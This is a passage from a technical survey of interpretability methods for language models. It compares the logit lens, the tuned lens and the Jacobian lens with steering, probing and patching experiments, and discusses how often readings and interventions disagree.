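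Qian and Scherrer call the early signal a default towards English, and found the same order of stages in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. This signal could explain part of the English lead in the lens, since it would favour English words whatever the concept. However, the activations that caused the switch came from prompts that asked for English, so the switch alone doesn't show that the signal is also present when the prompt asks for Norwegian.

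Qian and Scherrer find that the model selects a language other than English only after it has determined the content. This order also differs from the one in Llama-2, where patching transferred Italian before it transferred the concept. The studies used different models and prompts, so neither order is likely to hold for all multilingual models.

Other work supports the idea that English has a special status as an output language. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that pushing the activation about 0.3% of its length towards the average English activation switched every Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese response to English. The responses still described the images reasonably well. Weak pushes in the other direction did not restore the original language. However, this asymmetry concerns the language of the answer, and a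 model could tend to answer in English while representing concepts in a language-neutral way.

An English pivot is easier to test when the model writes it down. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied AI agents that translate a task into English, plan in English and answer in the original language. At first, deleting the English step seemed to help all four models. After a correction for text length, deletion made behaviour less consistent across languages, in proportion to how much each model relied on English. The effect was clear in the three models that used English heavily and absent in the fourth. This is good evidence that those agents use written English, but weak evidence about whether their activations contain an English stage.

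### What the lens got right

Patching confirmed, as the readings had suggested, that meaning is available in the middle layers in a form that works across languages, and that Gemma settles on a non-English output language only afterward. The studies also agree that the dominant training language affects what the lens shows. None of this required the model to translate anything into English words, and the lens could not show whether it did.

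Schut and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. A single-word translation task has one right answer, while an open-ended sentence leaves the model to select its topic words, and English may matter more for that selection. They also suggest that a model may encode a concept in several ways and use only some of them when it generates text.

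*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* swaps English word directions during a Chinese prompt, which tests whether the model uses the information in those directions. But in the two-coordinate example, the direction for "flower" is also the direction for the concept, so a successful swap would fit both an English pivot and a shared concept. English words with two meanings could distinguish these explanations. For example, French uses "rive" for a river bank and "banque" for a financial bank. If a model translating from French to Chinese kept only the English word "bank" in its middle layers, it would lose this difference before choosing the Chinese word.

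## How often do readings and interventions disagree?

The multilingual experiments examined a few readings closely. Estimating how often readings mislead requires many readings, an intervention for each, and a rule for deciding when the two disagree. Researchers have made several such comparisons since 2024, and the share of disagreements ranges from a few percent to about 90%, mostly because the rules differ.

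### Tasks that steering can trigger but the lens can't read

*Steerable but Not Decodable* makes the broadest comparison, covering 12 short tasks, such as naming a country's capital, forming a plural or giving a word's first letter, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. For each of the 72 task-model pairs, the paper checks whether the logit lens ranks the correct answer highly and whether a function vector can make the model produce it.

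A function vector is a direction that stands for a task instead of a word. For capitals, the paper averages the last token's activation over prompts that include correct examples of countries and their capitals, and subtracts the average over prompts without examples:

v = average h (with examples) − average h (without examples).

It then adds αv, with α between 0.5 and 5, to the last token's activation on a new prompt without examples. If this works, the model names the capital of the country the prompt mentions.

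Each test has a threshold of 10% of prompts. For the lens, a prompt counts toward the threshold if the answer's first token is in the top ten at the best layer.

| | Steering passes | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Lens passes** | 58 | 3 |
| **Lens fails** | 10 | 1 |

Cases where steering produced an answer that the lens could not read were about three times as common as cases where the lens could read an answer that steering could not produce. The paper had predicted that most disagreements would be of the second kind. In the case with the widest gap, steering made the instruction-tuned Llama give a word's first letter 96% of the time, while the lens ranked that letter in the top ten on at most 4.7% of prompts.

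The function vectors were also unreadable. Even for tasks where steering worked more than 90% of the time, their top 50 tokens included fragments such as "aber" and "oman" and almost no correct answers. The paper concludes that a function vector contains an instruction for later layers to carry out. That seems right and not very surprising, because the same vector has to work for every country and so can't encode any particular capital.

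### Would a stronger decoder find the answers?

The answers might be present in a form that the unembedding can't decode, so the paper tried two other decoders on the failures. One was a simplified tuned lens, which rescales and shifts each coordinate to bring an intermediate activation closer to the final one. It brought only 1 of 14 cases over the threshold. (The table has 10 such cases, and at least one of the extra four is a sentiment-reversal task, which the table scores by a different rule.) This version can't mix coordinates, so it would miss a rotated answer that a full tuned lens could recover.

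The other decoder was a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer. The paper trained it on the correct answers and tested it on words left out of training. Following Hewitt and Liang, it also trained a control probe on shuffled answers. A case counted as recovered only if the real probe beat the control by at least 5 percentage points, and five of the 10 cases did. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, the correct letter was in the probe's top ten 91.2% of the time, compared with 34.6% for the control and 8.1% for the lens.

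In all six models, the real probe had an object's correct colour in its top ten 82 to 88% of the time, but the control did at least as well. There are few common colours, so a probe can score highly by listing them without using the activation.

### Problems with the count

Some of the gap probably comes from the scoring. For most tasks, the steering score counts the answer anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas the lens score counts only the answer's first token in the next position. For capitals in the base Llama model, steering reached 88%, yet even after steering the right token was in the lens's top ten at most 7.8% of the time. At the last layer, the lens is the model's own output step, so "Paris" must rank highly there if the model is about to write it. The model may have written something else first, or the lens score may have been computed for the wrong variant of the token, such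 as one without a leading space. Neither would be evidence that the vector worked through a hidden channel.

The totals also depend on how one combines the eight phrasings of each task. The paper defines steering success by the average over phrasings and lists only nine of the 12 tasks as steerable in the base Llama model. But the table counts all 12 as steerable, including naming the category a word belongs to, which averaged 8.5%. Applying the paper's definition to this one model would change the counts of the two kinds of disagreement from 10 and 3 to 9 and 5. Three of those five involve the sentiment task, where the lens only has to distinguish positive from negative and could pass by chance.

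So the ratio of 10 to 3 is fragile. The 10 cases also come from only five tasks, and the paper chose the best combination of layer and strength for steering but only the best layer for the lens.

Even a perfect count would be weak evidence about what the models normally use, because the original activation may not have contained the answer that the lens failed to find. Something like this happened with object colours in the instruction-tuned Mistral model. The right colour appeared in the lens's top ten on 1.2% of prompts before steering and 91.8% afterwards, so the lens could read the answer once the model was computing it.

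### When a readable signal barely steers

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example of the rarer disagreement in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B questions about real and invented places, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the invented places from the real ones perfectly. The logit lens also separated the two groups at layer 25, with an AUROC of 0.913, based on how evenly the probability was spread over its top five tokens.

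Galeone and colleagues then took the difference between the average activations for invented and real entities and added it to the model's activations. This direction also separated the groups perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. A direction built from W_U to favour cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The" worked somewhat better, reducing invented answers from about 70% to 40%.

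Reading and steering did agree for output format. Gemma normally wraps JSON in code-block markers. The difference between the W_U rows for an opening brace and the code marker showed which format the model would choose. Adding that difference to the activations in layers 20 to 25 removed the markers from every answer, while changing the activation by only 0.6% of its length.

The failure with invented places shows that a direction that detects something perfectly can still be a poor choice for changing the behaviour one cares about. It doesn't show that Gemma ignores whether a place is real, since the model may recognise an invented name and use that information for something other than refusing to answer.

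### Scoring methods by their edits

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, compared the logit lens, the tuned lens, sparse autoencoders and probes by turning each into an editing tool. With the logit lens, they convert an activation into logits, raise the logit of a chosen word above all the others, and convert the result back:

z = W_U h, then h′ = W_U⁺ z′,

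where z′ is the edited list of logits and W_U⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W_U. The tuned lens works in the same way with its learned map included. For a sparse autoencoder, they raise the feature's activation, and for a probe, they add its weight vector.

The test covered four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B. It used ten topics that are easy to detect in text, including coffee, yoga, snow and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" An edit counted as successful if the topic appeared in the next 30 tokens. Another language model rated how coherent the text was, and its ratings agreed well with those of human readers.

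When the text stayed within one point of its usual coherence score, edits through the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and edits through the tuned lens about 60%. Sparse autoencoders and probes did worse. The probes identified every topic with 100% accuracy on test sentences, but edits through them had to be much larger to have a reasonable effect. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned accidental features of the training sentences. The autoencoders did worse because of bad labels. For example, a feature labelled "coffee" sometimes referred to beans. Asking for the topic in the prompt worked better than every editing method in the three models where the researchers could try it.

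Bhalla and colleagues selected the words in advance and forced them into the activations. They did not test whether the words that the lens showed during ordinary runs mattered, so a success rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of all logit lens readings are wrong.

Their test also suits the lenses unusually well because the goal was to make a particular word appear. The row of W_U for "yoga" directly raises that word's logit, so the edit can work even if no later layer uses the concept, as in the leakage that Zahedi and colleagues found with added vectors. The logit lens was more limited for French, because there was no suitable set of tokens to raise, whereas other methods could push a model towards answering in French.

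The changes made through the lenses were almost perpendicular to those made through the autoencoders, even when both produced the topic. A successful edit along one direction therefore doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction.

### Do projected labels predict what a feature does?

A label taken from a feature's vocabulary projection implies that amplifying the feature will make the model write about the top-ranked words. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction on thousands of sparse autoencoder features and MLP neurons in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1.

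They compared three sources for a label:

- the tokens at the top and bottom of the feature's vocabulary projection, which they call a correlative method;
- the tokens whose logits changed most when they amplified the feature on 32 random snippets of text, which is an intervention;
- the texts that activated the feature most strongly.

A language model turned each source into a short description of a feature. The same model then used the description to pick which of three sets of text had been generated with that feature amplified. The other two sets were generated with other random features amplified, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

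For residual stream features in Gemma-2 2B, descriptions from the projection led to the right choice 56.5% of the time. Descriptions from the measured token changes did so 54.9% of the time, and those from the activating texts 49.2%, each with a margin of about 2 points. The intervention therefore gave no better descriptions than the projection. Projections did worse for features in early layers, as expected if later layers transform what the feature adds.

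This test is easy to pass, because a vague description can be enough to pick out one set of texts from three, particularly when the other two come from unrelated features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also warn that the scores are fairly noisy and depend on how they prompted the model that wrote the descriptions.

They compared projection labels with activating-text labels by hand for 100 features. The two labels were similar for 41% of features. For another 46%, the projection label was either more general or added something that combined with the other label. For example, a feature might respond to business text and promote words about war, which together give "trade war". For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear connection. But all 100 features had passed tests of both labels, which would exclude many of the worst mismatches. A mismatch also isn't necessarily an error, since a feature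 can respond to one thing and promote another.

### Adding the indirect effects

Because a label can pass while most of its individual words are wrong, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, compared lists of words. They steered with each feature on 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the rankings. They then counted how many of these were among the 25 tokens each method predicted.

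Their own method, also called Query Lens, includes the effects that pass through later layers. Suppose two attention modules or MLPs follow a feature with vector v. Let J₁ and J₂ be the matrices that give each module's response to a small change in its input. The change in the final residual stream is approximately

(I + J₂)(I + J₁)v = v + J₁v + J₂v + J₂J₁v.

The first term is the part of v that reaches the end unchanged, and the logit lens projects only this term. The next two terms are each module's response to v, and the last is the second module's response to the first module's response. Query Lens multiplies the whole sum by W_U. In GPT-2 small, this changed one feature's reading from fragments such as "resil" and "soDeliveryDate" to "forestry", "deforestation" and "forests".

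The table shows the share of the 25 most promoted tokens that each method predicted. The last column shows another intervention, in which Lee and colleagues set the feature's activation to 10 on a reference text and recorded which logits rose most.

| Model | Logit lens | Query Lens | Intervention on a reference text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12.6% | 15.2% | 12.7% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1% | 10.6% | 9.7% |
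| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8% | 9.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3% | 9.4% | 8.9% |

The logit lens's predictions disagreed with the results of steering for nine words in ten. An intervention on the same feature did hardly any better, so much of the mismatch must come from differences in text, strength and scoring. The scoring gives too much weight to obscure tokens. A token that climbs from 30,000th place to 10,000th counts for far more than one that climbs from 50th to first, although only the latter is likely to change what the model writes.

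Adding indirect effects increased the overlap by 1 to 4.5 points, and the gain was larger for features further from the output. This fits the idea that the logit lens goes wrong partly because it leaves out later layers. But the average gain in the two largest models was about the size of the margin of error, and none of the models has more than 2 billion parameters.

### A vision model that counts

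Huang and Chang (2025) found both kinds of disagreement in a single network in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They used linear probes, so their results concern readable information in general and not vocabulary projections. Their model was a vision transformer trained to count black shapes in simple images. It had one token for each square of the image and an extra token, CLS, that collected information from the others and supplied the final answer.

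Huang and Chang paired an image containing objects A and B with one containing only A. When they copied the middle-layer activation on A's token from the two-object run into the one-object run, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2. Object A was the same in both images, so its token must have contained information about the rest of the scene. Yet probes could not accurately recover the total count from object tokens at that depth.

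In the last layers, probes recovered the count from object tokens more than 90% of the time, but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes also read the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only near the last layer. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still writing to CLS in between, which would overwrite a patch.

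The object tokens are inactive at the end partly because the model reads its answer from CLS, so an object token can't affect the answer after the last attention module. The count that seems hidden in the middle layers may be a partial count, which a probe for the exact total would score as wrong. When Huang and Chang copied one object's token from a three-object image into a one-object run, the answer rose to 2 but never to 3. They observed the general pattern in 20 pairs of images, all in one model.

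### Why there is no single rate

Whether a direction has an effect depends on the prompt as well as on the direction. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break down the effect of a small step along a direction v on the total probability of a concept's words:

effect ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv).

Here Jv is the resulting change in the logits, and r is a list with a 1 for each of the concept's words and a 0 for every other token. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor measures how much the step changes the output. The second is small when the concept's words are very unlikely or almost certain in that context. The third measures whether the step favours those words over others.

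They tested this with 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The effect was 84% smaller when the first factor was low and 95% smaller when the second was low, compared with cases where all three factors were high. When the third was low, adding a concept's direction could make its words less likely. The best direction for a concept also changed with context, and in most of the models the cosine between two such directions stayed below 0.2. A word direction that does nothing in one prompt may therefore have a strong effect in another, and a disagreement rate measured on questions about capitals may not hold for ordinary text.

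Shafran and Geva also retrained probes using only directions that strongly affect the output. Detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering scores improved by 17 to 118%, depending on the model. Some of the weak steering in earlier studies may therefore be due to how researchers fitted the probes, rather than to models not using what the probes detect.

Whether readings and interventions agree also depends on where in the model they are made. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained lenses for the residual stream, attention and MLPs throughout a model. They found that the components where a behaviour is most visible are not always those where interventions change it most. Reading and intervening at the same place can therefore show a disagreement even though the model uses the information elsewhere.

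These studies show that both kinds of disagreement occur and that accurate detection can occur alongside weak control, but they don't show which kind of disagreement is more common in ordinary use. The four-way table is the only direct count of both kinds in language models, and their proportions depend on the scoring method. The other language-model studies mostly measure how well researchers can push a model towards a chosen word, concept or behaviour. None ran the test needed to estimate how often a model ignores the top word in a reading. Researchers would have to sample readings at random from ordinary text, remove each top word's direction, and compare the damage with that from removing a related word's direction.

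## Can a better projection measure causes?

The logit lens leaves out whatever the later layers do with an activation, which explains part of its disagreement with interventions. Two newer methods, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, are meant to correct for this by multiplying the activation by a matrix before applying the unembedding. Researchers train the tuned lens's matrix to predict the model's output, but compute the Jacobian lens's matrix from the effects of small changes to the activation, so only the Jacobian lens measures a causal effect. It averages that effect over many contexts, so it still can't show what the model uses in a particular prompt.

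### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues gave each layer ℓ its own matrix A_ℓ and constant vector b_ℓ, which changes the reading to

softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)).

The vector b_ℓ stands in for the average of what the later layers add, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix A_ℓ allows for the possibility that a middle layer represents a feature along a different direction from the final layer. Belrose and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise

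KL(model's final distribution ‖ tuned lens distribution),

averaged over positions in ordinary text. The loss is zero when the lens gives every token exactly the probability that the model will give it. Because the target is the model's output and not the correct next word, the lens gains nothing by learning more about the text than the model has.

The tuned lens predicted the next word better than the logit lens at every depth and removed most of its bias towards certain tokens. It also worked on BLOOM and OPT 125M, where the logit lens often returns the input token in more than half the layers.

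However, the loss involves no interventions, so it can't separate coordinates that always vary together. In the three-coordinate toy model, prompts about landmarks produce the activation (0, 2s, 3s), where s is 1 or −1, and only the third coordinate affects the output. The model's score for Rome relative to Paris is 3s. A tuned lens matches it on every prompt if its weights on the second and third coordinates satisfy

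2w₂ + 3w₃ = 3.

Many pairs of weights make the lens's score match the model's. Belrose and colleagues start training with A_ℓ equal to the identity matrix. If both kinds of landmark are equally common, plain gradient descent from that starting point would reach weights of about 1.15 and 0.23. Setting the second coordinate to zero would then reduce the lens's score from 3 to 0.69, while the model's score would stay at 3.

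### Two causal checks

Belrose and colleagues therefore tested whether the tuned lens depends on the same directions as the model. In causal basis extraction, they search for the direction v whose removal changes the lens's output most. They define its influence as

σ(v) = average KL(lens(h) ‖ lens(h without v)),

where removing v means setting the amount of v to its average over the dataset. They then look for the next most influential direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. Finally, they remove each direction from the model's own activations and measure how much the model's output changes.

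At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens and a small one on the model, which is good evidence that the lens was not relying on something the model does not use. But the correlation compares only the sizes of the effects, so a direction could make "dog" more likely in the lens's prediction and "cat" more likely in the model's.

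The second check, stimulus-response alignment, tests whether the lens's predictions change in the same way as the model's. Belrose and colleagues replaced the part of one token's activation that lies along the ten most influential directions at a layer with the same part from another, randomly chosen text. They recorded the change in the lens's log-probabilities (the stimulus) and in the model's (the response), then calculated the cosine similarity between the two, giving more weight to tokens to which the model assigns higher probability. In Pythia 160M, the similarity was higher in later layers, and it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

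A lens can pass both checks and still give a misleading reading. Suppose that in the champagne prompt, the activation at layer 20 contains "France" and a request for a capital, but the model has not yet retrieved "Paris". The tuned lens can learn to raise the scores of all French answers when "France" is present and of all capitals when a capital is requested. Together, these put "Paris" first, which lowers the loss. Removing "France" then changes the output of both the lens and the model, and replacing it with "China" moves both from "Paris" to "Beijing". The lens matches the model on both checks, although its top word is not in the activation yet.

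A lens that gave "France" would score worse on stimulus-response alignment, because its output would change from "France" to "China" while the model's changed from "Paris" to "Beijing". Lenses score better on this check when they predict the model's output, which someone looking for intermediate steps wants to avoid.

### Deriving the Jacobian lens

Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Take the activation h at layer ℓ and position t, and hold the rest of the prompt fixed. Let F(h) be the final residual stream vector at position t′, which is either the same position or a later one. For a small change δ,

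F(h + δ) ≈ F(h) + Kδ.

K is the Jacobian of the final vector with respect to h. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i of the final vector per unit change in coordinate j of h. Ignoring the final normalisation, W_U K δ is the change in the logits from changing h by δ. It includes the effects through the direct path and all paths through later layers, as Query Lens does for sparse autoencoder features.

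Because the model is nonlinear, K differs from prompt to prompt. According to the paper, the Jacobian for one prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with the particular use that the prompt makes of it. To isolate the disposition, the researchers average over source positions, target positions and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t.

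The reading is then softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)), and the logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix. *REVEAL* (2026) notes that the published code sums the effects on target positions instead of averaging them. For prompts of equal length, summing only multiplies the average over all pairs of positions by a constant, which the normalisation cancels.

In the toy model, the final vector is (0, h₃, h₃), so the Jacobian is

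```
0  0  0
0  0  1
0  0  1
```

Multiplying by W_U gives the direction (0, 0, 1) for Rome and (0, 0, 0) for Paris. On the original activation, (0, 2, 3), the Jacobian lens therefore gives Rome 3 and Paris 0, which the logit lens could not do. The 3 comes from the coordinate that the model uses, and the lens also predicts the model's scores correctly after all three interventions.

The lens does so well because the toy layer is linear, so its derivative is the same everywhere. In a real model, the derivative describes a small change, but the lens applies it to the whole activation. Suppose a word's logit stays at 0 until some coordinate reaches 2, then rises by 1 for each further unit. When the coordinate is 3, the logit and its derivative are both 1. The lens multiplies the derivative by the coordinate and gives a score of 3, but removing the coordinate would lower the logit by only 1.

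### How the three lenses compare

The appendices of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compare the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one prompt, the model has to identify Mars before it can give the planet's colour. The layer numbers below are percentages of the model's depth.

| Lens | Top readings, from the early middle layers onwards |
|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |
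| Logit lens | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" until about layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
| Tuned lens | "red" from layer 38 onwards |

The paper describes the tuned lens as tending to "skip ahead" to the output. "Mars" appeared in the lens's readings at some layers, but it ranked below the lens's predictions for the model's output.

For a broader test, the researchers assembled six sets of prompts with known intermediates that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The sets included two-step questions, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. A lens counted as recovering an intermediate if the word was among its top k tokens at any layer, and the score combined the results for many values of k. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on the two-step questions and a set about associations, and substantial on the other four.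 On the two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's directions also changed the output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions.

The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on the rhymes and the associations. In those prompts, the token after the tested position was a line break or a full stop, so training the lens to predict the next token did little to make it show anything else.

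These tests suit the Jacobian lens's purpose, and the researchers who built the lens also chose the prompts. But similar differences appear in other work. *J-Space* (2026), an introduction to the method, applies both lenses to Gemma-3-4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens ranks "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, whereas "spider" appears in the logit lens only after layer 26. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a model describes a sport without naming it. At layer 42, the Jacobian lens gives the sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens shows pieces of punctuation.

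The choice of lens matters more at some layers than at others. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the logit lens, tuned lens, and Jacobian lens all failed to give meaningful readings. The tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity there, and nearly all of the lens's advantage in predicting the output came from its bias term b_ℓ, which is the same for every prompt. The Jacobian lens began to show intermediates between layers 38 and 58. From layer 62 to 92, the logit lens increasingly agreed with the Jacobian lens, and in the last few layers all three showed the next token.

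The Jacobian lens also needed little data, beating the other two lenses with only ten prompts. Each 128-token prompt contains 8,256 pairs of source and target positions, so ten prompts provide many derivatives to average, though they cover few topics.

### The failed replication on GPT-2

An independent replication fitted the Jacobian lens to GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium and compared it with the logit lens, mainly by how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested on GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 on GPT-2 medium, where the exception was practically a tie. More fitting data did not change the result. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved the Jacobian lens's median rank in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, which was still far behind the logit lens.

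The original paper reports a similar result on Sonnet 4.5, where the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token and was worse than the logit lens through most of the network. The measure penalises the Jacobian lens for doing what it is meant to do. In the Mars prompt, the next token is "red", so every layer where the lens shows "Mars" counts as an error.

The replication also tested tokens up to five positions ahead, and the logit lens did better again. This result is harder to dismiss, since the Jacobian lens includes effects on later positions. But many tokens in ordinary text are commas and words like "the", and predicting them differs from finding a concept that the model represents and may never output. The logit lens also works reasonably well on GPT-2, as Belrose and colleagues note, so a correction has less to improve.

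Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured the two abilities separately on Qwen3-8B. For next-token prediction, they counted how many layers in a row, going back from the end, had the actual next token at the top of the reading. For intermediates, they counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate was in the top ten. They then rebuilt the Jacobian lens from only some of the pairs of positions:

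| Effects included in the average | Next-token layers | Places showing the intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.7 |
| On the same position only | 1.00 | 17.1 |
| On later positions only | 0.63 | 15.0 |
| The strongest 20% | 1.00 | 22.1 |

Keeping only the effects on the same position made the lens better at predicting the next token but worse at showing intermediates, so a poor next-token score doesn't mean that a lens is poor at its intended task. The two abilities are not independent, though, because leaving out those effects made the lens worse at both.

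The replication shows that the Jacobian lens predicts GPT-2's output poorly. We don't yet know whether the lens finds intermediate steps in models that small. Testing this would require prompts that GPT-2 can solve and whose intermediate steps are known.

### Why derivatives and regression can differ

The tuned lens is a form of regression, which finds the map that best predicts one quantity from another. Regression and derivatives both produce a linear approximation of what the later layers do, but their readings differ greatly.

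One explanation is that regression picks up everything that tends to follow from a concept, including what later layers will compute from it. A derivative describes the effect of adding slightly more of the concept to the activation. Such a small increase usually isn't enough to trigger further computation, so the derivative mostly reflects what the activation already contains.

Suppose an activation contains an amount f of "France", which is 1 in half of all prompts and 0 in the rest. The residual stream carries f to the end, where it adds f to the logit of "France". A later layer also looks up the capital, and adds 5 to the logit of "Paris" if f is above 0.5. The two methods give these slopes:

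| Method | Effect of f on "France" | Effect of f on "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 1 | 5 |
| Average derivative | 1 | 0 |

When f is 1, regression ranks "Paris" first and the derivative ranks "France" first. The derivative for "Paris" is zero because moving f from 1 to 1.01 does not cross the threshold. The derivative's ranking describes the activation better, but it is not a better measure of use. The model uses "France" to reach "Paris", and removing "France" would lower the logit of "Paris" by 5. The derivative does not capture this effect, and "France" appears in its ranking only because the residual stream carries "France" directly to its own logit.

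Yan and colleagues worked out when the two methods agree. Let y be the average of the final vectors at the current and later positions. If y is a smooth function of h, and h follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), then

average derivative of y = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹.

The right-hand side is the least-squares regression slope. The result follows from Stein's lemma, a standard identity in statistics. If f in the "France" example follows a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as before, both 0.5, and the threshold is very slightly smooth, many prompts have values of f near the threshold, where the derivative is very large. Regression and the average derivative then both give a slope of about 4 for "Paris", and the Jacobian lens skips ahead too.

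So taking derivatives does not in itself prevent skipping ahead. Whether it does depends on how the activations are distributed, and Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that real activations are far from Gaussian. A few coordinates have extreme values, and some activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues derive an exact formula for the gap this causes and report that it was largest in the early layers of Qwen3-8B.

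Their theorem also treats the output as a function of one activation alone, but the output depends on the rest of the prompt too. In the Gemma experiments on questions about US states, "Texas" was readable at the answer position, but the model used the information at the token "Dallas". Regression at the answer position would find a strong relationship between "Texas" and "Austin" because they occur together, but the derivative there would be close to zero because changing the "Texas" information at that position has almost no effect on the output. This difference remains even if every activation is Gaussian, and it is the best reason to call the Jacobian lens causal.

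The measured gap between the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens does not isolate this difference, because the two lenses also have different targets. The tuned lens predicts only the next token, while the Jacobian lens also covers later positions. A cleaner comparison would fit a regression to the same average of final vectors.

### What an average effect leaves out

Barez and colleagues write that the match between an activation and a word's Jacobian lens direction measures how strongly the activation will promote that word, but this is true only on average. For example, two prompts might begin with the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower, after which one asks which country the tower is in and the other asks for the sum of 3 and 4. Later text can't affect earlier positions, so the activation on "Tower" and its reading are identical in both prompts. If "France" is in that reading, the model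 may well use it to answer the first question, but it is irrelevant to the second. *J-Space* says that an intervention is still necessary to establish a causal role in a particular prompt.

Averaging can also hide a strong effect. Suppose a direction represents that a statement is true. It raises "yes" by 1 when the question is whether the statement is true, and lowers "yes" by 1 when the question is whether it is false. If the two questions are equally common, the average effect is

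½ × (+1) + ½ × (−1) = 0.

The Jacobian lens would show nothing, although the model uses the direction every time.

Ostrow and colleagues make this precise. For a direction v of length 1, they split the size of the average effect into three factors:

‖J_ℓ v‖ = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c.

The first factor, a, is the average size of the effect before any cancellation. The lag coherence, ρ_τ, is the share of this effect left after averaging over later positions, and the context coherence, ρ_c, is the share of the remainder left after then averaging over contexts. Both shares lie between 0 and 1. In the example about true statements, a is 1 and ρ_c is 0. The lens therefore gives more weight to information with a similar effect across many positions and contexts, such as a document's topic, than to information that changes from word to word, such as grammar.

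The theory was tested on small transformers trained to predict sequences generated by three hidden variables. Another symbol in the sequence could reverse the meaning of a variable's observed value. This meaning was never reversed for one variable, reversed an eighth of the time for another, and reversed half the time for the third. As predicted, the Jacobian lens ranked the variables by how consistent they were. But the effects of the least consistent variable cancelled much less than the theory implied, perhaps because the transformers had learned to undo the reversals. How often effects cancel completely in large language models is unknown.

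*JLD* (2026) applies a variant of the lens to a vision model and avoids this cancellation by squaring the effects before averaging them. Squaring identifies the directions that matter, but it discards the sign, so it cannot show which word a direction promotes.

The lens is also unreliable in layers far from the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* leaves open whether the early layers contain little that the model could put into words, or whether the average derivative over so many layers is too crude to read what is there. Yan and colleagues' results give some support to the second explanation, because in Qwen3-8B the linear approximation's errors shrank as the layer being read got closer to the final one.

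The Jacobian lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it has none for a concept that takes several tokens to write. The lens showed "black" when Claude considered blackmail in one test, and "phot" for photosynthesis. It recovered intermediate concepts much less often when their names were longer.

To cover such words, the researchers built a "template lens". They had Claude write passages leading up to each of about 12,700 common words and averaged the model's activations just before the word would appear. They then subtracted the average for the other words and corrected for correlations between coordinates. The template lens showed "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" in full and worked about equally well for words of any length. But much like the tuned lens, it learns from the contexts in which a word comes next, and it also sometimes skipped ahead to the answer.

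## What happens when the concepts read by the Jacobian lens are changed?

Changing the concepts often changes the model's answer to match, but not in every task. Most of the experiments use the coordinate swap, which exchanges the amounts of two word directions in an activation. In the clearest case, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Jacobian lens showed the same word in four tasks, but swapping it changed the answers in only two. The paper ran most of its tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

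### One word in four tasks

The test used eight short passages that never name the language they are in. The researchers asked Sonnet to name the language, to answer a question that depends on it, to continue the passage, or to say whether the passage switches languages partway through. They then repeated each task while swapping the true language for another at every token of the question. For one Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" and "French" had these effects:

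| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
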